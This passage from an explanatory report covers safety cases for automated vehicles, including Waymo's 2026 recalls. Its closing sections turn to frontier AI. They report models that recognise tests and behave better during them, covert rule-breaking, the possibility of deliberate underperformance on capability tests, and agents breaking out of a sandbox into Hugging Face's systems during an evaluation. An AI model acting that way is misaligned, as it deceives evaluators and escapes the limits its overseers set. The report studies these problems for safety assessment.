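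This criticism also applies to the conservative Bayesian calculations described earlier, in which the required mileage depends on the engineer's prior confidence. That confidence has to come from an argument like the one in the safety case, so if the engineer cannot tell from the argument whether it should be 50% or 90%, the required mileage is uncertain by a factor of four. Numbers are easier to defend for single pieces of evidence, such as the three million encounters, because they come from a count. But that count was wrong because the labellers had missed the same people the detector missed.

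### Language models as critics and reviewers

Writing defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 Turbo understands eliminative argumentation. Its answers to 22 questions averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect). The questions tested knowledge of the notation, and the researchers left finding defeaters in real safety cases to later work.

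Gohar and Lutz tested this with the older GPT-3.5. They used 123 defeaters that human analysts had written for two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model received one claim at a time, with no further information about the system. It fully reproduced more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly reproduced more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five plausible defeaters that the analysts of the battery case had overlooked, including one about attacks by birds, which are a real hazard for drones.

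The model did worst on defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim at CERN depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not. Hidden assumptions are also what a biased team most needs help finding. The test measured how many known defeaters the model found, not how many bad suggestions an analyst would have to read. Gohar and Lutz mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints.

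Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four complete safety and security cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for the part of Apollo's driving software that predicts how other road users will move. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five runs each, which produced 960 reviews, each with a grade for the safety case. The models' grades agreed about as well as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between −0.16 and 0.15. These values overstate the disagreement, because the average grades all fell within a narrow band, and kappa can be low in such data even when the grades are close. Still, a manufacturer could not treat such a grade as an independent verdict.

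One of the researchers rated the usefulness of the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With detailed instructions and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, scored 1.9 for finding formal errors and 3.0 for criticising the argument itself. All four models invented problems and missed some unsupported claims. In the infusion pump case, for instance, two different goals are labelled G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although one of them had it.

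These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the error rates probably no longer apply. Yu and colleagues had to rely on a co-author's ratings because, they report, no public collection of safety cases with agreed lists of flaws exists. That problem may persist even as models improve. They also report that Graydon and a NASA colleague, Lehman, reviewed the field in 2025 and concluded that more research was needed to determine whether language models can do such work automatically. Until then, a manufacturer can safely use a model to suggest extra defeaters, since a person can reject the bad ones. Relying on the model's approval is riskier, because nobody sees the flaws it missed.

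### Defeater Cards

A list of defeaters helps a reviewer only if the entries are specific. Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and that safety cases seldom record who raised a doubt or why somebody dismissed it. They derived 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers and turned them into a standard form, the Defeater Card. The team uses it to record what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it applies, and how they are dealing with it. A shortened card for the dark coat might read as follows.

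| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The detector misses people in dark coats at dusk. Attacks G3 and Sn2. Found by a simulator search and confirmed on infrared video. |
| Why? | 30 cases in three million encounters, ten times the limit. Assumes that the infrared video shows everyone. |
| Who? | Two perception engineers and an outside labelling team. |
| When? | At dusk. Check again after every retraining. |
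| Where? | Pedestrian detector, on city streets. |
| How? | Limit of 30 km/h at dusk until the retrained detector passes. Underpasses remain a doubt. |

An engineer who joins the company two years later could see from this card why the car slows down at dusk and what has to happen before anyone removes the limit.

Defeater Cards are still a proposal. Gohar and colleagues filled them in for a drone and for a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more, but left user studies to future work. They have shown that the cards fit different systems, but not that they help people find more flaws or make better decisions. Their drone card has two gaps. It counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit, and it lists radar clutter as a cause of the problem although the proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing at the sun. Both gaps are easy to spot because the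 card puts the cause, the limit and the remedy on one page.

A manufacturer filling in a form can still choose convenient doubts, a practice Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". The manufacturer of the pedestrian car could fill in 50 cards about minor problems, resolve them all and never mention electric scooters. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, assessment by outsiders, and software that extracts defeaters from logs and past failures as possible remedies. Logs can contain failures nobody thought of, including a near miss with a scooter, but the manufacturer usually controls them, so an outside assessor would need access to the logs as well as the cards.

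## What standards and regulators ask for

An outside assessor also needs criteria for judging a safety case. These could be steps that the maker of the pedestrian car must carry out, a level of safety that the car must reach, or both. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official checks them against such criteria before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts when a defect appears, and some states, including California, also require a permit for driverless cars. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it.

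### Prescribed steps or a goal

A manufacturer complies with a prescriptive rule by carrying out the steps it lists, such as the coverage tests in DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software. Under a goal-based rule, the regulator states a result, such as an acceptably low risk to pedestrians. The manufacturer chooses how to achieve that result and argues in a safety case that it has done so.

The best reason to prescribe steps is that anyone can check whether they were followed. Two inspectors with the same list will usually reach the same verdict, and a manufacturer can't argue that a missing test was unnecessary. The list also preserves lessons from accidents that a new team may never have heard of. A simple rule that no hazard may stay open would have stopped the Nimrod safety case.

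People can write a list of required steps only for technology they already understand. A pedestrian detector could pass every coverage test in DO-178C and still miss people in dark coats. Its manufacturer would then have followed the steps without having shown that the risk is low. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) makes a similar argument for automated vehicles, whose developers often use technology that no standard covers yet. Wagner and Carlan both work at Edge Case, an American engineering firm that helps companies write safety cases and also assesses them.

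A goal-based rule does not specify who decides how much risk is acceptable, and in the car industry it is often the manufacturer. The international standard ISO 21448 calls for the absence of unreasonable risk, but Wagner and Carlan note that what counts as unreasonable depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. One manufacturer could tolerate one violation per 100 million crossings, another could tolerate one per million, and both could claim to comply.

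### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. In the car that brakes for pedestrians, the standard applies to a broken camera cable or a memory error that corrupts the braking force. It does little to address a detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, because nothing has malfunctioned.

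ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as someone in a dark coat at dusk, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they were already known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design, then look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process is the closest the road standards come to requiring falsification.

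ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to trained components. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. Engineers start from a safety requirement for the vehicle, derive requirements for the trained component and its data, and then argue that the component meets them. A detector's accuracy therefore counts only if engineers can trace the required figure to a safety requirement for the vehicle, which the SMIRK team could not have done for its 93%.

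UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to the safety case for the whole vehicle. According to Wagner and Carlan, it guides engineers with prompts such as "Have you considered this?" and sets out a process for independent assessment. It is a goal-based standard with a long checklist, and the manufacturer chooses how to answer each prompt. A prompt about unusual road users might have led the pedestrian car's team to think of electric scooters. The prompts also preserve some of the experience that makes prescriptive lists valuable, without specifying a test for every hazard.

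### Approval by an authority

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe administers vehicle rules that the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries share. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and passed it on for a final vote. Under the draft, the manufacturer must have a safety management system and present a safety case. The approval authority examines both, then confirms some of the claims with its own tests on a track and on public roads. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must also show that its simulator is credible for that use. Few of the studies of the reality gap have shown this for collision rates.

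Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister decides whether to authorise a car as self-driving. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the car must pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The authorisation states where and in what circumstances the car passes, so it contains an operational design domain. Each car also has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure the car continues to pass. Giving false or misleading safety information is an offence, with heavier consequences when someone dies or is seriously injured. This matters because an authority can judge only the evidence the manufacturer provides.

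A statement of safety principles will define what "safely" means. The draft contains ten principles and sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers who responded to the government's consultation, point out that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average driver may be tired or distracted. So a comparison with average drivers, such as the one Waymo publishes, couldn't show whether a car meets the standard.

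In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade body techUK welcomes the decision to describe behaviours instead of setting numerical targets. A described behaviour helps to judge whether a crash with the child who steps out from behind a parked van counts as avoidable, which the search methods left to the engineer. A careful and competent driver slows down beside parked vans where children might be about, so a car that passes them at 50 km/h falls short even if its detector is perfect. But describing a behaviour doesn't settle how often the car may fail to show it. Two assessors who agree that the car should slow down could still disagree about whether to accept one that does so beside 999 vans out of 1,000.

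One draft principle is that self-driving vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A manufacturer would then need separate results for people in wheelchairs, for example. The principles do not expressly cover data collection or monitoring, which Clinch and Chamberlayne consider crucial. As of October 2026, the government was analysing the responses, and Parliament still had to approve the final text. Many provisions of the Act were not in force at the start of the year.

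### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have traditionally prescribed the steps developers must follow, and they are trying to write new ones for trained components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. An applicant defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and verifies the trained model and then the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Developers trained the aircraft-taxiing network described earlier only in clear weather, so it would fail at the data stage if its approved conditions included overcast skies.

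In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal to turn such guidance into formal specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments. Industry is working on the details in a joint standard from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The drafts set out a development process for components trained on labelled data. Engineers pass requirements down from the aircraft to the component, then feed the test results back into the safety assessment of the whole system. An authority would still have to accept the standard as a way of complying with its rules.

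A July 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to address learned AI first and to gain experience with low-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. Until it has specific rules, it judges each project within the existing certification system.

The table compares who judges the evidence, how the frameworks treat a search for failures and where test results for a component enter.

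| Framework | Who judges | Search for failures | Component results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Reviewers independent of the developers | Testers inject faults, depending on the risk | Support requirements on hardware and software |
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer, against limits it sets | Required, by any suitable method | Support an argument about remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The manufacturer and its reviewers | Expected for weaknesses of the trained part | Support requirements derived from the vehicle's |
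| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | Accepted as evidence | Support claims about the whole vehicle |
| UN draft regulation | The approval authority | Accepted, and the authority adds its own tests | Enter through the safety case |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The Secretary of State | No method prescribed | No set route |
| EASA guidance | EASA | Tests in adverse and unusual conditions | Enter through the system safety assessment |
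| FAA | The FAA, project by project | No general rule for AI | Enter through the system safety assessment |

None of these frameworks specifies how likely a search must be to find a flaw. A team can report that it looked for triggering conditions whether it ran simulated annealing for an afternoon or four different algorithms for a month. To tell these searches apart, an assessor has to ask about planted faults or rerun the search with another algorithm. How to use evidence about components to support a claim about the whole system is also less settled than the table suggests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists combining evidence from different parts of a system among the unsolved research problems.

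### The audit of Aurora's safety case

In 2026, Aurora, an American company that runs driverless trucks, paid Edge Case to review its safety case independently. Edge Case's announcement describes a three-month audit. The firm examined the structure of the entire case and checked a sample of the claims, which it selected itself. It assessed the case against NHTSA's published safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other industry guidance, and found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

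All three findings concern the safety case. A case can be clearly structured, follow good practice and be up to date even if one of its claims about the truck is false. The announcement goes further by referring to the system's readiness for American highways and to claims supported by hard facts. That description of the claims may well be justified for those in the sample, but it is harder to justify for the rest.

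Suppose an auditor checks 100 of a safety case's 1,000 claims at random. If 20 claims lack proper evidence, the chance of missing all 20 is about 12%. If only one does, the chance of missing it is 90%. Sampling is therefore a good test of whether a company is generally careful, but it can easily miss a single unsupported claim that could lead to a death. An auditor can improve the odds by sampling the most safety-critical claims more heavily. Edge Case does not publish the size of its sample, how it chose the claims or any weakness it found.

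The independence of the audit is also open to question. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on the board of Edge Case. Edge Case discloses this and says he takes no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence reports. That should prevent direct interference, but the staff still know that they are judging a paying client whose chief executive helps to oversee their own firm. American rules would not let a financial auditor have such a tie to a listed company it audits. Edge Case also says it has experience writing UL 4600, so it is competent to judge whether a case follows that standard but may be less likely to notice what the standard leaves out.

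The audit was still broader than most. In *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the companies describe it as one of the first reviews of a whole safety case, where earlier reviews covered single technologies or test results. Aurora says that its teams assess the evidence for each claim, and that a safety review board hears every quarter about assumptions, limitations and open findings. Readers would learn more about the remaining risk from a published list of those open findings than from the statement that the case is well structured.

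Waymo (2025) reports that it commissioned a similar review from TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, which spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry best practice. About five months later, Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones on freeways. The audit may have been careful even so, since a company with a sound procedure for writing safety cases can still make a false assumption in one of them.

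### Testing assumptions after approval

Wagner and Carlan accept that a manufacturer cannot gather enough data on accidents before it puts a car on the road. They suggest basing the decision to release the car on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from service, and then checking continually whether the safety case still holds. To do this, engineers attach safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with limits, to the claims in the safety case. The evidence supporting a claim mostly dates from before the assessment, but indicators are meant to detect that the claim might be false, and they continue the attempt to refute it after the car has gone on sale.

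Lagging indicators count harm or near misses, such as crashes and traffic violations, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as sensor faults or missed detections. On the first day of service, every indicator should be within its limit, but there is too little data to be confident that it will stay there. If an indicator later exceeds its limit, the manufacturer investigates and may have to take the whole fleet off the road.

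For the pedestrian car, one claim was that the detector misses a person ten times in a row in at most one in a million encounters of a certain kind. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet ten crossing pedestrians an hour, and one crossing in 100 is of this kind. The fleet has 1,000 such encounters a day. If dark coats raise the true rate to one in 100,000, the first run of ten misses will come after about 100 days on average, and the second after 200. If the claim were true, two such runs within 200 days would have a probability of less than 2%, so the manufacturer should stop and investigate after the second, by which time two people have probably been in serious danger.

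A leading indicator could give an earlier warning. Runs of five misses are more common than runs of ten, so a rise in them would show up sooner. But short runs can be a bad guide to long ones, as the example of people who are hard to see showed. Wagner and Carlan therefore want engineers to keep comparing predictions from the leading indicators with what happens later.

Either indicator also needs a record of misses, but a detector cannot log a person it never detects. If it first detects someone at 15 m, software can go back and count the earlier images in which that person was visible but missed. If it never detects them, only another source, such as lidar, an infrared camera or a complaint from the pedestrian, will reveal the miss. A manufacturer that relies on the detector's own log could therefore get a perfect result even though the worst failures were never recorded.

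A runtime monitor checks an assumption during the drive, before anyone is harmed. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a trained controller normally drives and a monitor hands over to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. They also want each trained component to have a written contract stating when its output is reliable, so that the monitor has specific conditions to check. Engineers can build such a monitor only for an assumption they have written down. The car in the pedestrian example could measure its tyre grip. If it could brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 8, the simpler controller would limit its speed to 41 km/h, so that it could still stop within 19.5 m, its stopping distance from 50 km/h on a dry road.

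Incident reports can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. Companies that operate automated cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA. But a system that collects only crashes will miss incidents such as a car driving through a closed construction zone without hitting anyone, which refutes a safety assumption just as clearly as a crash does.

### Waymo's flooded roads and construction zones

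On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The design had in effect assumed that slowing down was a sufficient response on such roads, and this one drive refuted that assumption. The car would still have passed a test of whether its perception system can recognise flood water.

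Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. No car had to visit a workshop, because Waymo owns the cars and had already applied the restrictions to all of them. NHTSA replied that Waymo's report lacked a description of the remedy and required an amended report. The first restrictions were apparently not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, as SFist (2026) reports, problems with cars driving into flooded areas.

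The construction zones took longer to deal with. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The early November dates come from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
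| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and looked for the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board reviewed the events | It decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 | The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November |

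According to Waymo, the May events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Tests of the perception system could have exposed a failure of recognition but not a fault in the priorities, which appears only when the rest of the system has to choose between two dangers.

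The 13 events before the recall fell on only three days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout of cones, the next probably will too. Treating the 13 events as independent would overstate how much evidence they provide about other closures. They may involve only a few layouts, and a repair that handles all of those could easily fail on another.

The June update introduced a new safety assumption, that the cars now stayed out of closed lanes, which failed a little over four months after Waymo returned to freeways. Waymo emphasised that the November incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV judged the cars to be a hazard despite the corrective actions, because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV also cited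 a car on Highway 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other came after a collision at a junction, where a car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

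None of this contradicts Waymo's low injury rate, because closed lanes are a small part of all driving.

Until November, Waymo could drive on freeways unless somebody found a hazard. The ban shifted the burden of proof to Waymo, which must now show the DMV that its corrections work both in construction zones and around emergency vehicles, according to the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The DMV has not announced a numerical target. If Waymo's cars handled 300 varied closures without entering any, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week, this would still allow up to ten entries a week. The evidence is also hard to collect because the ban covers driverless testing on California's freeways. It will have to come from simulators, closed tracks, other states or perhaps cars with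 a human driver on board. A convincing test would use closures unlike those of April, May and November, since the developers will have corrected the software for those.

### Approving the next version

Each of Waymo's remedies was a new version of the system, which Waymo could put on the road without federal approval. An earlier recall shows the risk. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses, and police had issued 12 citations between September and November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that Waymo updated all affected cars by 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that, a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

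Countries that approve vehicles in advance have more control. A UN regulation on software updates requires a manufacturer to have an approved process for managing them and to return to the authority when an update affects something the original approval covered. Someone still has to work out what an update affects. Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, in which software links every claim to the latest test results and marks the claims that a change might invalidate. This would work well for the brake controller, where changing one threshold affects a few identifiable claims. But retraining the detector affects every claim about it, so the manufacturer would save little testing.

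The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, which lets the manufacturer release new versions that stay within the plan without a new application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks the changes could introduce. For the pedestrian car, such a plan might allow retraining on new kinds of clothing, provided that the new detector passes the dusk test and a new simulator search. The manufacturer would have to commit to these tests before it knew the results, so it could not lower the standard if a new version failed.

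Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Waymo could have planned for better recognition of cones, but probably not for every conflict between a closed lane and another hazard on the freeway. Easier updates could also tempt a manufacturer to release a car too early and repair it later. Wagner and Carlan reject that reasoning and want the acceptable risk at launch to be set by industry practice, regulation and social expectations, however quickly developers can issue a fix.

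## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Carmakers can at least compare a safety case with published standards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that, in 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models (such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents) had no standard for how much assurance a given risk requires. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

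AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, explain why each system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so the explanation could come long before release. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Google DeepMind published a safety case about one such risk the same year.

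A safety case covers a system in a given context, and that context is hard to define for a general-purpose model. The makers of the car in the pedestrian example can limit their claim to city streets at up to 50 km/h. The developer of a language model cannot list in advance the situations it will be used in, because people use the same model to write poems, check contracts and run software on their computers.

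General-purpose models also lack a stable operational distribution. Some users look for requests that get harmful help from a model, whereas pedestrians don't look for coats that a detector will miss. If one user succeeds, others can copy the request, and a failure that came up once in a billion conversations may come up thousands of times the next day. A failure rate measured on last month's conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate after such a request spreads.

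### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer can manage without an operational design domain by claiming that the model could not cause a particular harm in any realistic setting. This is an inability argument, and it has five steps:

1. Name a harm and an ability that a model would need to contribute to it. For example, a criminal without technical training might use a model to attack a company's network.
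2. Choose tasks that any model with this ability could complete, preferably easier ones than a real attack.
3. Try hard to get the model to complete them, which testers call elicitation. They give the model tools and plenty of time, reword the task, repeat it and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks.
4. If the model still fails, infer that it lacks the ability.
5. Conclude that releasing the model adds no unacceptable risk of this harm, even without safeguards.

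The inference in step 4 is only as good as the attempt in step 3, just as it is with a search that finds no crashes. If experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, a failed attempt that would have revealed it 90% of the time lowers that chance to 2.4%, but one that would have revealed it only 30% of the time lowers it to 15%.

A few failed attempts are especially weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success, and an attacker may be willing to make thousands.

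The safety policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, include evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. But in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz argues that no team, however skilled, can elicit as much as the internet will after a release, so developers should set their limits with a margin. He seems right, because users keep finding better tools and instructions for released models, so an inability argument can go out of date even if the model isn't retrained.

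Testers could estimate the power of their elicitation by planting an ability in a model. One team trains the model to have an ability that it normally doesn't show, and another team, which doesn't know what the ability is, tries to elicit it. As with planted faults in a detector, the result is informative only if real hidden abilities resemble the planted ones.

A developer can no longer use this argument once a model succeeds at the tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and in September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. A developer in this position has to argue either that safeguards will prevent the harm or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

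### Doubts and confidence in a cyber case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of building cases around defeaters, to an inability argument about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the model would not make attackers who use known methods more dangerous in any realistic setting and that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

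Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has invented, so the second claim needs indirect support. In a hypothetical example, the developer argues that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It adds that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

Assurance 2.0 requires a side claim for each gap in this reasoning. The seven days are enough only if detection, a review of the safety case and the shutdown follow one another without delay. A successful shutdown drill supports the case only if it resembled a real emergency, and evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure is one defeater. The record of past attacks supports the case only if AI-assisted attacks would do no more damage than earlier ones. That last side claim looks the weakest, since AI could make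 attacks faster and more numerous. The example also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't take it offline.

The method also separates confidence in a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. One measure of weight is the probability of the claim after the evidence minus its probability before. In the earlier example, the strong elicitation attempt raises confidence that the model lacks the ability from 80% to 97.6%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points. The weak attempt raises it to 85%, a gain of 5 points. A reader who saw only the 85% might attribute it to the test, although most of that confidence was there beforehand.

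Confidence in the whole argument is much harder to obtain. The researchers calculated it for a fragment with seven components, all of which must be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on judgements about the future, and a complete case would have many more than seven components. Several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the others could still support the claim if one failed.

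They obtained probabilities for individual claims by having language models play the experts in a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Other people can repeat this more easily than a meeting of human experts, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Practitioners are generally sceptical of such figures. In interviews the researchers cite, 13 of 19 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. The researchers put more trust in outside critics who are explicitly asked to find flaws in the case.

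### Simplifications that are true enough

A company that buys access to a model may want to reuse the developer's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this with Google DeepMind's published case on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. Google DeepMind argued that a model that fails tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. In the trial, a fictional robotics company wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people.

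Barrett and colleagues looked for simplifications in the case and asked whether each was "true enough" for the company's decision. For example, the stopping distance calculated for the pedestrian car assumes that the brakes slow the car at exactly 8 m/s². This is never exactly true. It is close enough on a dry road, but dangerously wrong on a wet one, where the car takes longer to stop.

Some of the case's assumptions did not carry over. Barrett and colleagues withdrew a justification for oversight that the robotics company would have inherited, and raised three doubts about the claim that the agent could be taken out of use in time. The first was that people need time to respond after they detect a problem. The second was that the agent's capabilities may grow while the claim is still in force. The third was that some of the agent's code may already be in robots that customers own, and withdrawing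 the agent would not affect that code.

Barrett and colleagues found the search for simplifications to be one of the two most valuable additions to current practice. It led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, but did not try them on anyone. They report that frontier developers do not yet offer customers safety cases for a model as a component, so a real robotics company would have to start with far less.

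### Models that recognise a test

The pedestrian detector may do worse on simulated coats than on real ones, but being tested doesn't make it perform better. Volkswagen engineers, by contrast, programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, partly because their training text contains many descriptions of AI tests.

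In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They showed models about 1,000 transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each was to come from a test. When its ratings were compared for one test transcript and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the test higher 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test. Suppressing the internal signals linked to this recognition made it misbehave somewhat more often. OpenAI also reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

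In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained the model o3 against covert rule-breaking and reduced it from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert rule-breaking rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. In Apollo's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

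A safety case can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model completes 3,000 tests without a harmful action, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful actions below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. Even that limit may be too low, because the situations most likely to trigger harmful actions are probably the ones that look most like tests. If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same kind add no evidence about its behaviour outside them.

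Most of these measurements concern how a model behaves, but an inability argument depends on what the model can do, and it would fail if the model recognised a test of dangerous skills and deliberately did badly. Training the model further on the test tasks is a partial safeguard because it rewards success. More realistic tests would help with both problems. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

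### When the test itself does harm

A simulated crash injures nobody, and on the Californian test track the car hit a dummy. Tests of AI agents are less separated from the real world. An agent acts through a computer in both testing and real use, and during a test only the restrictions around that computer, called a sandbox, keep the agent's actions from affecting other people's systems.

Those restrictions failed several times in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar incidents followed, and that California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 cases of loss of control.

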